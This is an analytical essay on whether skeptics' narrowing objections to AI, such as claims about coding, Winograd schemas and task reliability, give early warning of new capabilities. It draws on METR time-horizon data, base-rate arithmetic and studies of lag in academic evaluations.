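# What skeptics say AI models cannot do, as a signal for forecasting capabilities

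## What counts as an objection, and what counts as a signal

Claims about what machines cannot do are older than the electronic computer, and they change as machines improve. Here, an objection is a public statement that AI models cannot do something, or do it too unreliably to count. A skeptic is anyone who makes such a statement, expert or not, and the word carries no judgement. Objections often narrow from a claim that models cannot do a task at all to a claim that they fail at it in some cases. People who forecast AI capabilities want to know whether this narrowing is a signal that models will soon master the task. It might only reflect progress that models have already made, or critics' psychology and choice of topics.

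Computer programming shows the pattern. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on examples, and in May 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, wrote in *The limitations of deep learning* that programming was "out of reach" for it, however much data anyone supplied. Even millions of product descriptions paired with finished source code, he wrote, would not be enough to train a model to turn a description into a codebase. By December 2024 a typical complaint was milder. In *The premise trap*, David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, likened AI to a "superb junior programmer" whose solutions almost always needed substantial rework, though he hoped the piece would age badly. On 7 January 2026, in *Promoting AI agents*, he judged the newest coding agents, which run commands and tests on their own, "fully capable of producing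 production-grade contributions", though they wrote nowhere near 90% of his code, the share some enthusiasts reported. Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted in February. The Decoder, in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, called this a dramatic reversal of the skepticism Karpathy had voiced in October.

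By August 2026 the argument had narrowed. In another passage that Willison posted, the software developer Paul Dix described a million lines of AI-written code running on millions of developers' machines. He expected people to reply that this was easy because the AI had an "oracle", an existing version of the program in another language that it could check its work against.

The sequence joins statements by several people, and only Hansson and Karpathy visibly changed their minds. Dix was answering a reply he anticipated, which is weaker evidence than a reply some skeptic had made. Chollet's wording did narrow. In the 2025 edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he complains that models learn programs that work on some inputs and fail on others, and that renaming the variables in a block of code can spoil their performance. But he regards these as the same problems he pointed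 out in 2017, and thinks making models larger has brought no progress on them. A signal based on wording would count the change whether or not he meant it as a concession.

### Four strengths of objection

Objections differ in how much they rule out, and the most sweeping hold that no machine could ever do a given task. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) discusses a rigorous example. Results in mathematical logic, one of them Turing's own, show that for any given digital computer there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer, even with unlimited memory and time. Some people took this as proof that machines have a limitation that human minds do not. Turing accepted the results but disputed that inference, because nobody had shown that the human intellect is free of such limits, and because a person who outdoes one machine on such a question has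 not outdone all machines at once.

Other objections concern only the models of the day. Willison (2024) posted in December that many programming tasks were "beyond the reach of today's models", a claim that does not cover later models. People easily confuse this kind of claim with the claim that no machine could ever do the task. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything", and later readers took her to mean that no machine could. The physicist Douglas Hartree, whom Turing quotes with approval, read her more carefully in 1949. In his reading, the machines of her time did not seem to have this ability, and whether a later machine might have it was an open question.

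Chollet's 2017 post makes one claim about "current deep learning techniques" and another that no amount of data will help. Coding agents now do the task he named, producing a codebase from a written description. It is less clear whether they refute his theory, because he treats systems that search or adapt while working on a problem as a departure from the deep learning he was criticising. It therefore seems best to score an objection by the named task, not by the skeptic's theory, and to count it as overturned when a later model performs that task to the standard the skeptic set.

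A third sort of objection is that models can do the task, but unreliably, or badly in unusual cases. The 2025 textbook has several examples. Language models that couldn't use a calculator or run code added large numbers with only about 70% accuracy, and did better on common digits than on rare ones. Another example is the riddle "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is M + 1, since Alice counts too. According to Chollet, models got it right with the values of N and M that appear online, but got it wrong with other values.

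Finally, a skeptic can accept that a machine performs a task but deny that this means much. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. Chollet makes a similar point without appealing to emotion. In his view, engineers solved chess, Go and the bar exam "without featuring any intelligence".

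A test can support or refute only the claims about current models and about unreliability, because both concern existing models and tasks that somebody can set. An examiner can give a model the task once, or two hundred times with the details varied, and see whether the result supports the skeptic. The claims must be specific, though. "Many programming tasks" is untestable until someone names the tasks, and "unreliable" means little without a success rate that would count as reliable. One success at a clearly stated task would refute a claim of impossibility in principle, but no number of failures can confirm it, since a later machine may succeed. If the claim rests on a theorem, nobody learns anything from running the machine. Skeptics who deny that models really understand already accept that the models can succeed at the task, so no score counts against their claim.

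Some complaints that models lack understanding become testable once the skeptic says what understanding would let a model do. Turing imagined an examiner asking the machine that wrote a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its first line. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan, then explains why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day either. Chollet suggests that teachers can set a brand-new problem to tell whether a student understands the subject or has memorised old exam papers. Both tests replace a question about inner states with one about how well a model handles unfamiliar questions, and a forecaster can estimate when a model will pass.

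### Turing's list of disabilities

Turing's paper also contains the first catalogue of such claims, under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". Each takes the form that machines may do everything you have mentioned, but you will never make one do X. His examples of X include being kind, being friendly, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. Others are closer to what a benchmark might measure, such as using words properly, learning from experience, showing as much variety of behaviour as a person and doing something really new. The list also includes making mistakes, whereas skeptics now complain that models make too many.

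Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for these statements, and he thought they were generalizing from the machines they knew. A person has seen thousands of machines, each ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing called this scientific induction, mostly unconscious, and thought the sample was far too small. He compared it to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He attributed some of the supposed disabilities to a temporary shortage of storage. A machine that lacked variety of behaviour, he argued, simply lacked storage, and until shortly before he wrote, room for even a thousand digits had been very rare.

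If Turing was right, objections should lag behind what machines can do, because people base them on systems they have already seen and drop them only after seeing enough better ones. He offered this as a belief and had no data for it, but it gives a reason to expect objections to be a late signal even if skeptics are neither stubborn nor dishonest.

He also suspected that many of the claimed disabilities were really versions of Jefferson's argument. He wrote that critics are unimpressed by a description of how a machine could do one of these things, because they consider any mechanical method "rather base". This anticipates the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once machines have it. For a forecaster, it means that the ability a skeptic says AI lacks may not be what the skeptic cares about, and a model can gain that ability without changing the skeptic's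 mind.

### Who objects, and to what

Much criticism of AI is not about capability. Someone can believe that AI companies will never make a profit, or that they steal from artists, even if the models do everything their makers promise. Better models would not refute these complaints and might strengthen some of them. Objections about cost are a borderline case. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that Chollet designed to defeat memorisation, at a cost of more than $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet counted the expense against o3 because he defines intelligence as the efficient use of information and resources. His objection is partly about capability, but a forecaster can score an objection like this only if the skeptic states the budget before the test.

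The best-known classification of the critics is *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a December 2024 essay by Benjamin Riley, who writes on AI and education and counts himself a skeptic. He was responding to the journalist Casey Newton, who had divided skeptics into those who think AI is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake. Riley found eight groups, plus the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who belongs to several. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell and Chollet doubt that language models can reason, form abstractions or handle new problems, and linguists and neuroscientists question whether fluent language shows understanding. A technical group looks for odd failures and explains them; Willison, whom Riley placed there, thought the label sounded right. The remaining groups mostly argue about things other than capabilities, including the effect of machine-made art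 on culture, the power of technology companies, the business model, and exaggerated fears of catastrophe. Critics of AI in schools even assume the tools work, since they worry that students will use them to avoid thinking. Riley's groups suggest that perhaps half of the people whom journalists call AI skeptics make claims that bear on forecasting capabilities, though he was describing a movement and did not count anyone's statements. Measuring the debate in bulk can therefore mislead, because capability objections would become rarer if public attention moved from reasoning failures to electricity bills, even if no skeptic had narrowed an objection.

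### Leading and lagging indicators

The terms for judging such a signal come from economics. According to The Conference Board's *What are business cycles*, the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, developed a standard way of measuring business cycles in the early 20th century, and one of its committees determines when US recessions have occurred. The encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* sorts economic statistics by their timing relative to the committee's dates. Leading indicators generally turn before the economy peaks or bottoms out, coincident indicators turn at about the same time, and lagging indicators turn afterwards. The lead time is the interval between a change in the signal and the event it is meant to predict.

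Economists can do this because a committee dates the turning points and the statistics arrive on a schedule. Objections to AI have no such committee or schedule. In the programming case, taking Hansson's "junior programmer" essay of December 2024 as the signal and Karpathy's December 2025 as the event gives a lead time of a year, but other choices are defensible. In January 2026, the month of Hansson's favourable essay, Slashdot's *Ruby on Rails Creator Says AI Coding Tools Still Can't Match Most Junior Programmers* reported him saying on a podcast that people had written 95% of the code for his company's new product and that AI resembled "a flickering light bulb". He may well have recorded the podcast before he wrote the essay, but misdating an opinion by even a few months matters a good deal when the lead time is only about a year.

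The same change in an objection can also come after one event and before another. Skeptics had little reason to call AI a junior programmer until models were writing usable code, so they narrowed their objection after the first partial success, but before Hansson would trust an agent with production code. Narrowing can therefore help a forecaster only if the time between partial and dependable success is long enough to act on and does not vary too widely from task to task.

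### False alarms and base rates

One success story, picked after the event, cannot show how often an objection narrows without models then gaining the capability. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a list of objections compiled beforehand, including ones that did not narrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 40 objections on the list have narrowed, and that the forecaster waits a year.

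| | Overturned within a year | Still standing | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Not narrowed | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The 8 narrowed objections still standing are false alarms, and the 8 objections that fell without being narrowed first are events the signal missed. The bottom row gives the base rate, the share of all objections, narrowed or not, that models overturn in a year. A forecaster who ignored narrowing would give every objection a 50% chance of falling. One who used it would give narrowed objections a 60% chance and the rest 40%. The signal's value is the 20-point difference between the first two rows, not the 60% rate itself, because objections of every sort are falling quickly in this example.

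Knowing the exact rates for the narrowed objections and for the others improves a forecaster's score only slightly. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Answering 60% for the narrowed objections scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and answering 40% for the others scores the same, so the improvement is 0.01.

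If 12 of the 20 objections that had not narrowed also fell, the base rate would be 60%. Both forecasters would then give every objection a 60% chance of falling, and knowing which ones had narrowed would not improve the forecast. The statement about narrowed objections would still be true, so a list of narrowed objections that later fell, however long, is poor evidence that narrowing predicts a fall unless there is a comparison group.

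Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 20 objections in each group, the usual 95% margin of error on a 20-point difference is about 30 points either way, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points in the wrong direction to 50 points in the right one. A forecaster would need close to 50 objections in each group for that range to exclude zero, and more if many of them concerned the same ability, because one new model could refute them all at once.

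Forecasters can also watch benchmark scores approach saturation, where the top models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Another source is expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for asking specialists for dates or probabilities. If objections about programming narrow in the same months that programming scores rise, someone who already follows the scores may learn nothing more from the skeptics.

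## The case that narrowing objections give early warning

Some people who use AI every day write down what it almost manages, because they expect a later model to succeed. In a passage that Willison (2024) posted in July, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, advises organisations to keep an "impossibility list" of things that their own experiments show AI "can definitely not do today but which it can almost do". He says they should try the list again whenever a new model comes out. His example was inventing a satisfying puzzle or mystery, which no model could do at the time, although models were getting closer.

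Mollick recommends testing task by task because one ability is a poor guide to another. He and his co-authors call the uneven boundary of what AI can do the "jagged frontier". He told Sana Labs that models are good at some things and unexpectedly bad at others, and that the pattern keeps changing. His interviewer pointed out that models good enough to win gold at mathematical Olympiads had only just learned to count the Rs in "strawberry". In December 2024, in another passage Willison posted, Mollick asked whether firms had assigned anyone to run that week's new models through their own tests.

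S. Anand, who writes about working with language models, keeps a public list of things AI models cannot do and dates his corrections. He had written that agents could work alone for only six minutes, but in April 2026 he changed this to several hours. He had also written that models couldn't draw good sketch notes, but that month he noted that Google's image model Nano Banana could. He had not corrected the entries on making slides and following a style guide for charts, though he may not have retried them. In April he also added a much narrower entry, that models speak Dutch and Tamil well but not in specific accents.

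His corrections show when he recorded a change, which may be months after a model first managed the task. Mollick's rule covers only tasks that models nearly manage, so it depends on the assumption that models will master these sooner than tasks they fail hopelessly, and he gives no figures for that. Testing that assumption would require keeping a second list, of the hopeless failures, and retesting models on both.

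### Lines named in advance

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) suggests that objections keep falling because the limits critics propose for language models are "more like assumptions that we've made about the world" than physical laws. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of AI models and was about to join the AI company Anthropic, is responding to the common criticism that language models are improving but will hit a ceiling. Taller towers and hot-air balloons bring people nearer to the moon, and physics explains why they will never reach it, but he argues that no physical law sets a ceiling for language models. Only months earlier, people had been saying that nothing would surpass GPT-4. Developers then trained models that did, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and critics proposed a new limit. Carlini allows that this one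 might hold.

He includes himself among those who were wrong. Around 2021 he thought that training a model to predict the next word would never produce text that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name a precommitted line, a task whose completion would change their mind. He offers four candidates, and notes that models had already partly crossed three:

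- Learning from a handful of examples, which o3 had done on ARC-AGI.
- Producing work better than anything in the training data. Language models trained on the games of weak chess players have played better than any game they saw.
- Reasoning for more than a fixed number of steps. Models can do this by writing out intermediate steps.
- Generating new knowledge. Carlini thought this one might hold, but found it hard to define, since most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem.

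He also wants the line to be a "minimum demo", the least impressive result that would persuade the doubter. A model that settled whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science, would impress anyone, so a doubter who names that result commits to very little. This condition is useful for forecasting because a line set too far away gives no warning until long after models have become capable.

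Carlini proposes a test in which a critic publishes a set of tasks that people find trivial and that the critic expects no model to solve soon. Both sides then wait a year or two. He puts the chance that models solve the tasks in that time at about 70%. He writes that each time someone has tried this before, models solved the set within months. But he doesn't say how many times that was, and people may be more likely to remember the sets that were solved than the ones that weren't.

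His essay argues for wide uncertainty. He considers a five-year plateau possible and still believes that something fundamental will stop exponential growth, though he has no idea what. He therefore gives good reason to doubt that models will stop where a critic says they will, but early warning requires more than that. If models pass nearly every limit critics set within months, the base rate is already high, and knowing that an objection has narrowed may not improve the forecast. The case for early warning needs a mechanism that connects the change in an objection's wording to what models can do later.

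### From half the time to nearly always

One reason narrowing objections can give early warning is that models succeed at a task occasionally before they succeed reliably. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time, so an honest tester will often conclude that it can't do the task. Once the success rate reaches 50%, five straight failures happen only 3% of the time, and the tester will complain of unreliability instead. The new complaint therefore indicates that the model is partway to reliability. If the success rate keeps rising at a steady pace, a forecaster can estimate when the model will become dependable.

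Odds, the number of successes per failure, are a convenient measure of reliability. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1, 90% means 9, and 99% means 99. If the odds double every three months, going from 50% to 90% takes 3.17 doublings, or about 9.5 months, and going from 50% to 99% takes 6.63 doublings, or about 20 months. The rise from 90% to 99% therefore takes longer than the rise from 50% to 90%, so people who need very high reliability get the most warning.

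The calculation needs a rate of improvement and a starting point, and the wording of an objection includes neither. If the odds of success doubled once a year, going from 50% to 99% would take more than six years. Critics might also call a model unreliable whether it succeeds 20% or 95% of the time. If the odds doubled every three months, a model starting at 20% would need 26 months to reach 99%, and one starting at 95% would need seven.

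Measurements can fill in some of what the words leave out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of software tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the shorter length at which it should succeed four times in five. These are measures of difficulty, and the models themselves usually work several times faster than people. In a technical note, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to each model's results, which amounts to

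odds of success = (h/t)ᵝ

where h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task, and β says how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The ratio between a model's two horizons determines β.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR results showing that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The ratio between them is 5.5, so β is about 0.8. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, METR puts the 50% horizon at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at a little over one hour. The ratio is roughly ten, so β is about 0.6.

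METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If β stays fixed, the odds of success on any one task double every 3.6/β months, which is about 4.4 months with GPT-5's curve and six with Opus 4.6's. Both are slower than the three months in the example.

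| Time for the odds to double | 50% to 80% | 50% to 90% | 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the example) | 6 months | 9.5 months | 20 months |
| 4.4 months (GPT-5's curve) | 9 months | 14 months | 29 months |
| 6 months (Opus 4.6's curve) | 12 months | 19 months | 40 months |

Measurements so far roughly match the middle of the table. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. Ten months later the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was shorter than that, so going from 50% to 80% success on tasks of about an hour and a half took more than ten months. METR enlarged its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is inexact. The last column is an extrapolation. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It does expect the trend to be similar.

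The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems fairly solid, but the horizons themselves are much less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another, however, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

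The gap between the two horizons is uncertain too. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the same note, a single slope (β) shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each model. The apparent slowdown between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 may therefore be mostly noise.

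Lead times also depend on task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A complaint that models are unreliable at ten-minute tasks could therefore become obsolete at about the same time as many other complaints.

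### Skipped steps and stalls

The table shows averages over many tasks, and results on a single task can be very different. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that works about half the time may therefore be erratic on every task, or reliable on half of them and hopeless on the others. The arithmetic of doubling odds suits an erratic model but hardly applies to a task that a model fails every time.

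Narrowing objections can give early warning only if partial success makes full success more likely. METR's technical note allows a small test of this. It lists the six publicly available tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of a perfect score, along with the results of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

| Success rate of Opus 4.5 | Success rate of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
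| 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 0% | 100% |
| 0% | 83% |
| 0% | 0% |

All three tasks with partial success became dependable, or nearly so, and so did two of the three with none. The signal's supporters would expect that difference, but six tasks are too few to establish it, and four of the six are optimisation problems, at which Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good. The short lead time is a bigger problem for the signal's supporters. A critic who moved from "cannot" to "unreliable" because of Opus 4.5 would have given at most two and a half months' notice, and two tasks had no intermediate stage.

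Supporters can reply that the intermediate stage may have occurred unnoticed. METR typically gives a model eight attempts at each task, and a model that succeeds on a fifth of attempts has a 17% chance of failing all eight. More attempts would catch partial success earlier. This reply is fair, but it is a better argument for testing models repeatedly, as Mollick does, than for listening to critics.

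Progress can also stop at "mostly works". Carlini's example is the American space programme. NASA began in 1958 with 0.1% of the federal budget. Its share grew tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four, and someone watching could reasonably have expected a base on the moon. Then the share halved and never recovered. Carlini feared that language models were relying on the same sort of brute force, and pointed to GPT-4.5, which was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. That fear has not come true on METR's software tasks, where the length of task the best models can complete rose from about an hour and a half in April 2025, the month after he wrote, to about a working week in November 2026.

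Outside such tidy tasks, the "mostly works" stage has lasted longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on its staff's use of coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these data and Google's to calculate 80% horizons for real work inside the two companies. Faisal reports that these were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would imply. If so, the lead times in the table are too short for everyday work, perhaps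 by a lot.

A forecaster can allow for stalls by setting a date by which each narrowed objection should be proved wrong. If models were expected to go from 50% to 90% within about a year and a half and haven't after two years, the forecaster should stop assuming that the objection will soon be proved wrong.

When nobody can compute a success rate, the wording of objections may be the best evidence available. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers judge them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none was useful to the staff. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Informed judges narrowed their objection while the task stayed the same, so if narrowing gives early warning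 anywhere, it should do so here. The next few models will show whether it does.

### How hard it is to find a failure

A second mechanism is that critics look for failures, which become harder to find as models improve. The effort needed to find one is therefore a measure of capability. On this account, objections narrow because critics run out of simple examples and turn to odd cases. Chollet extends this idea to general intelligence, which he thinks will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. His ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to devise such tasks.

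Arithmetic gives the argument some support. Suppose a critic picks tasks at random from a large collection and a model succeeds at a share p of them. The critic needs 1/(1 − p) tries on average to find a failure, which is 2 tries at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. When a model improves from 98% to 99%, its benchmark score rises by only one point, but the average number of tries doubles from 50 to 100. The effort needed to find failures could therefore still track progress after benchmarks saturate.

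However, critics don't pick their examples at random, and there are a great many critics. If a million people each tried ten tasks on a model that succeeded 99.99% of the time, they would still find about a thousand failures, and the funniest would spread. A published failure shows that failures exist, but readers can't tell how rare they are without knowing the number of attempts. The same is true of a list of failures, such as those that Gary Marcus compiles. And once everyone knows a question that fools models, finding a failure takes no effort, even though the models have not got worse.

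Carlini finds such examples frustrating. People laugh at a model that miscounts the Rs in "strawberry" or ranks 9.11 above 9.7, but nobody, he writes, complains that a calculator makes a terrible hammer. He can't understand how people went from amazement that a model could recognise birds to mockery when it fails a task somebody has just made up. The argument from effort would predict that change, though Carlini doesn't treat it as a measure of progress. He would take seriously a critique that offered a whole set of simple tasks no model can solve, which is harder to produce than a single embarrassing answer.

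People also fail at trivial tasks, between 1 time in 200 and 1 in 100 according to research METR cites. A critic who demands that no failure exist is asking more of models than of people, and Chollet's criterion might never be met if it is read that strictly. A more workable version would give critics a fixed number of hours to find tasks that most people pass and a model usually fails, and repeat this with each new model. Researchers have taken a first step by measuring how often people can fool models. The critics would need to be about equally skilled each time, since more skilled critics would make a model look worse, and they would have to report the hours in which they found nothing.

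## The case that objections change too late or for other reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that experts usually call an advance distant until shortly before it happens. The essay is about AI that could match people at every kind of mental work, and it draws on examples from earlier technologies. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

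Anyone collecting quotations from mistaken pessimists would leave out the pessimists who were right, and Yudkowsky accepts that many people said flight was decades away when it was. He argues that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that they may be just as unable to see how two years before it happens. If experts say "fifty years" about as often when something is two years away as when it is decades away, hearing them say it shouldn't change a forecast.

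Yudkowsky thinks this happens partly because the people with the best ideas determine when an advance arrives, while everyone else judges from average knowledge. Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have now. He asked on Twitter how old a neural-network result must be before one computer science student could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. Employers pay leading researchers to work on whatever is barely possible, so their work feels hard however much the models improve, and a forecaster who waits for them to stop finding it hard will wait too long.

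One reader of the essay gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 rolls just before the 1 appears. Someone who says "about 20 more" every time is reasoning correctly but gives no warning that the 1 is coming. The chance of a 1 is the same on every roll, though, while a model's success rate can rise gradually. The die therefore seems a better comparison for advances that depend on a single missing idea than for ones that come from steady improvement.

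### Two answers from a panel

At a conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known AI researchers agree that general AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than they had spoken before. One said that a robot would not be able to unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said that systems then scoring 50% or 60% on Winograd schemas would not reach 80% or 90%, whatever techniques people used. Carlini later demanded a similar prediction from people who believe in fundamental limits.

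A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small", "it" is the suitcase. If "large" replaces "small", "it" is the trophy. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recount that Hector Levesque proposed such sentences as a test in 2011 because working out what the pronoun meant seemed to require common sense. He tried to rule out sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as one about a racecar going "fast" past a school bus, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a trick that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun, should score about 50%.

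People should score close to 100% on Winograd schemas. No system did much better than chance at a competition in 2016. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original sentences scored 57.1% in 2018. Since guessing earns 50%, the raw scores make the early systems look better than they were. The last column of the table below shows the share of answers a system would need to know to get its score if it guessed the rest.

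| Date | Score | Share known |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 50% | About 0% |
| 2018 | 57.1% | 14% |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | 45% |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | 80% |

On another version of the test, a system had already scored 89% in June 2019. Yudkowsky, writing in October 2017, thought the panellist's prediction had about a year left to run. It seems to have held, but systems passed 80% within about a year after the deadline. Yudkowsky also mentions a breakthrough a few months after the panel and cites a paper with scores of up to 70%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the scores in the table, so it may come from a smaller or easier set of sentences.

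The dishwasher prediction is harder to score because the panellist didn't say whether the robot had to work in any kitchen or only in one that engineers had prepared, or how many loads it had to put away without breaking anything.

The panel only partly supports Yudkowsky. An expert who had to be specific made a two-year prediction that came true, so experts do know something about the near future, and Yudkowsky allows for confident predictions over a year or two. But nobody could tell from the prediction how soon after the deadline models would beat the test. A skeptic who had switched in May 2019 from "can't do Winograd schemas" to "gets many of them wrong" would have given six months' notice of the 90% score. Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the challenge, co-wrote the paper declaring it defeated in January 2022, more than two years after that score, though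 they may have changed their minds much sooner.

But one early critic of the test, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, warned Davis by email in February 2011 that engineers would beat it with "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and learn nothing about understanding. Kocijan and colleagues now say he was right. Although he gave no date, he wrote eight years before the test was beaten, so critics had at least one of their reasons for discounting the result before it happened.

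### Papers about old models

Academic research adds further delay, because a paper may report the failures of a model that developers have since replaced. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) uses "underclaiming" to mean scholarly claims that make the best systems sound much less capable than they are. In 2017, Jia and Liang altered the passages in a reading test in ways that fooled AI systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a newer system scored 69 on that version, roughly halving the errors. Tal Linzen's award-winning 2020 paper still cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

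Bowman also looked at a random sample of ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median lag was nearly three years. The sample was small, and he found a lag of two years at another conference later that year. He accepts that good analysis takes time, but thinks many of these researchers could have tested a newer model with little extra work. Newer models might have given very different results. On one version of the Winograd test, with only a few training examples, BERT did slightly worse than chance and the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

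The delay continued into 2025 and 2026. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models and recorded the age of the newest model in each. The median age was 246 days in 2023, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. Of the 2026 publications for which she could identify a successor model, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Faster peer review would help only a little, because 81% of the journal articles that appeared after a successor's release had also been submitted after it.

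Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) report in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* that the average lag in medicine grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. They attribute this mostly to researchers' choice of models. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% used a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than preprints, although only 22 trials were in that group.

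A delay of this length can leave almost no warning. Suppose a new model succeeds at a task half the time, and a journal article reports this 569 days after the model's release, the median for journal articles in Gabashvili's 2026 data. If the odds of success double every 4.4 to six months, as METR's curves implied for software tasks, the newest models will succeed 90% to 95% of the time when the article appears. On the same assumptions, a preprint with the 2026 median delay of 228 days would give some warning, because the newest models would succeed 70% to 77% of the time when it appeared.

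Even this may be too generous, because researchers often test a model that was not the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and, where possible, compared the best model in each with the best on the market at the time of testing. On an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, the median gap was 10.5 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year. Most papers did not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed one six months before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the gap was only 3.5 points.

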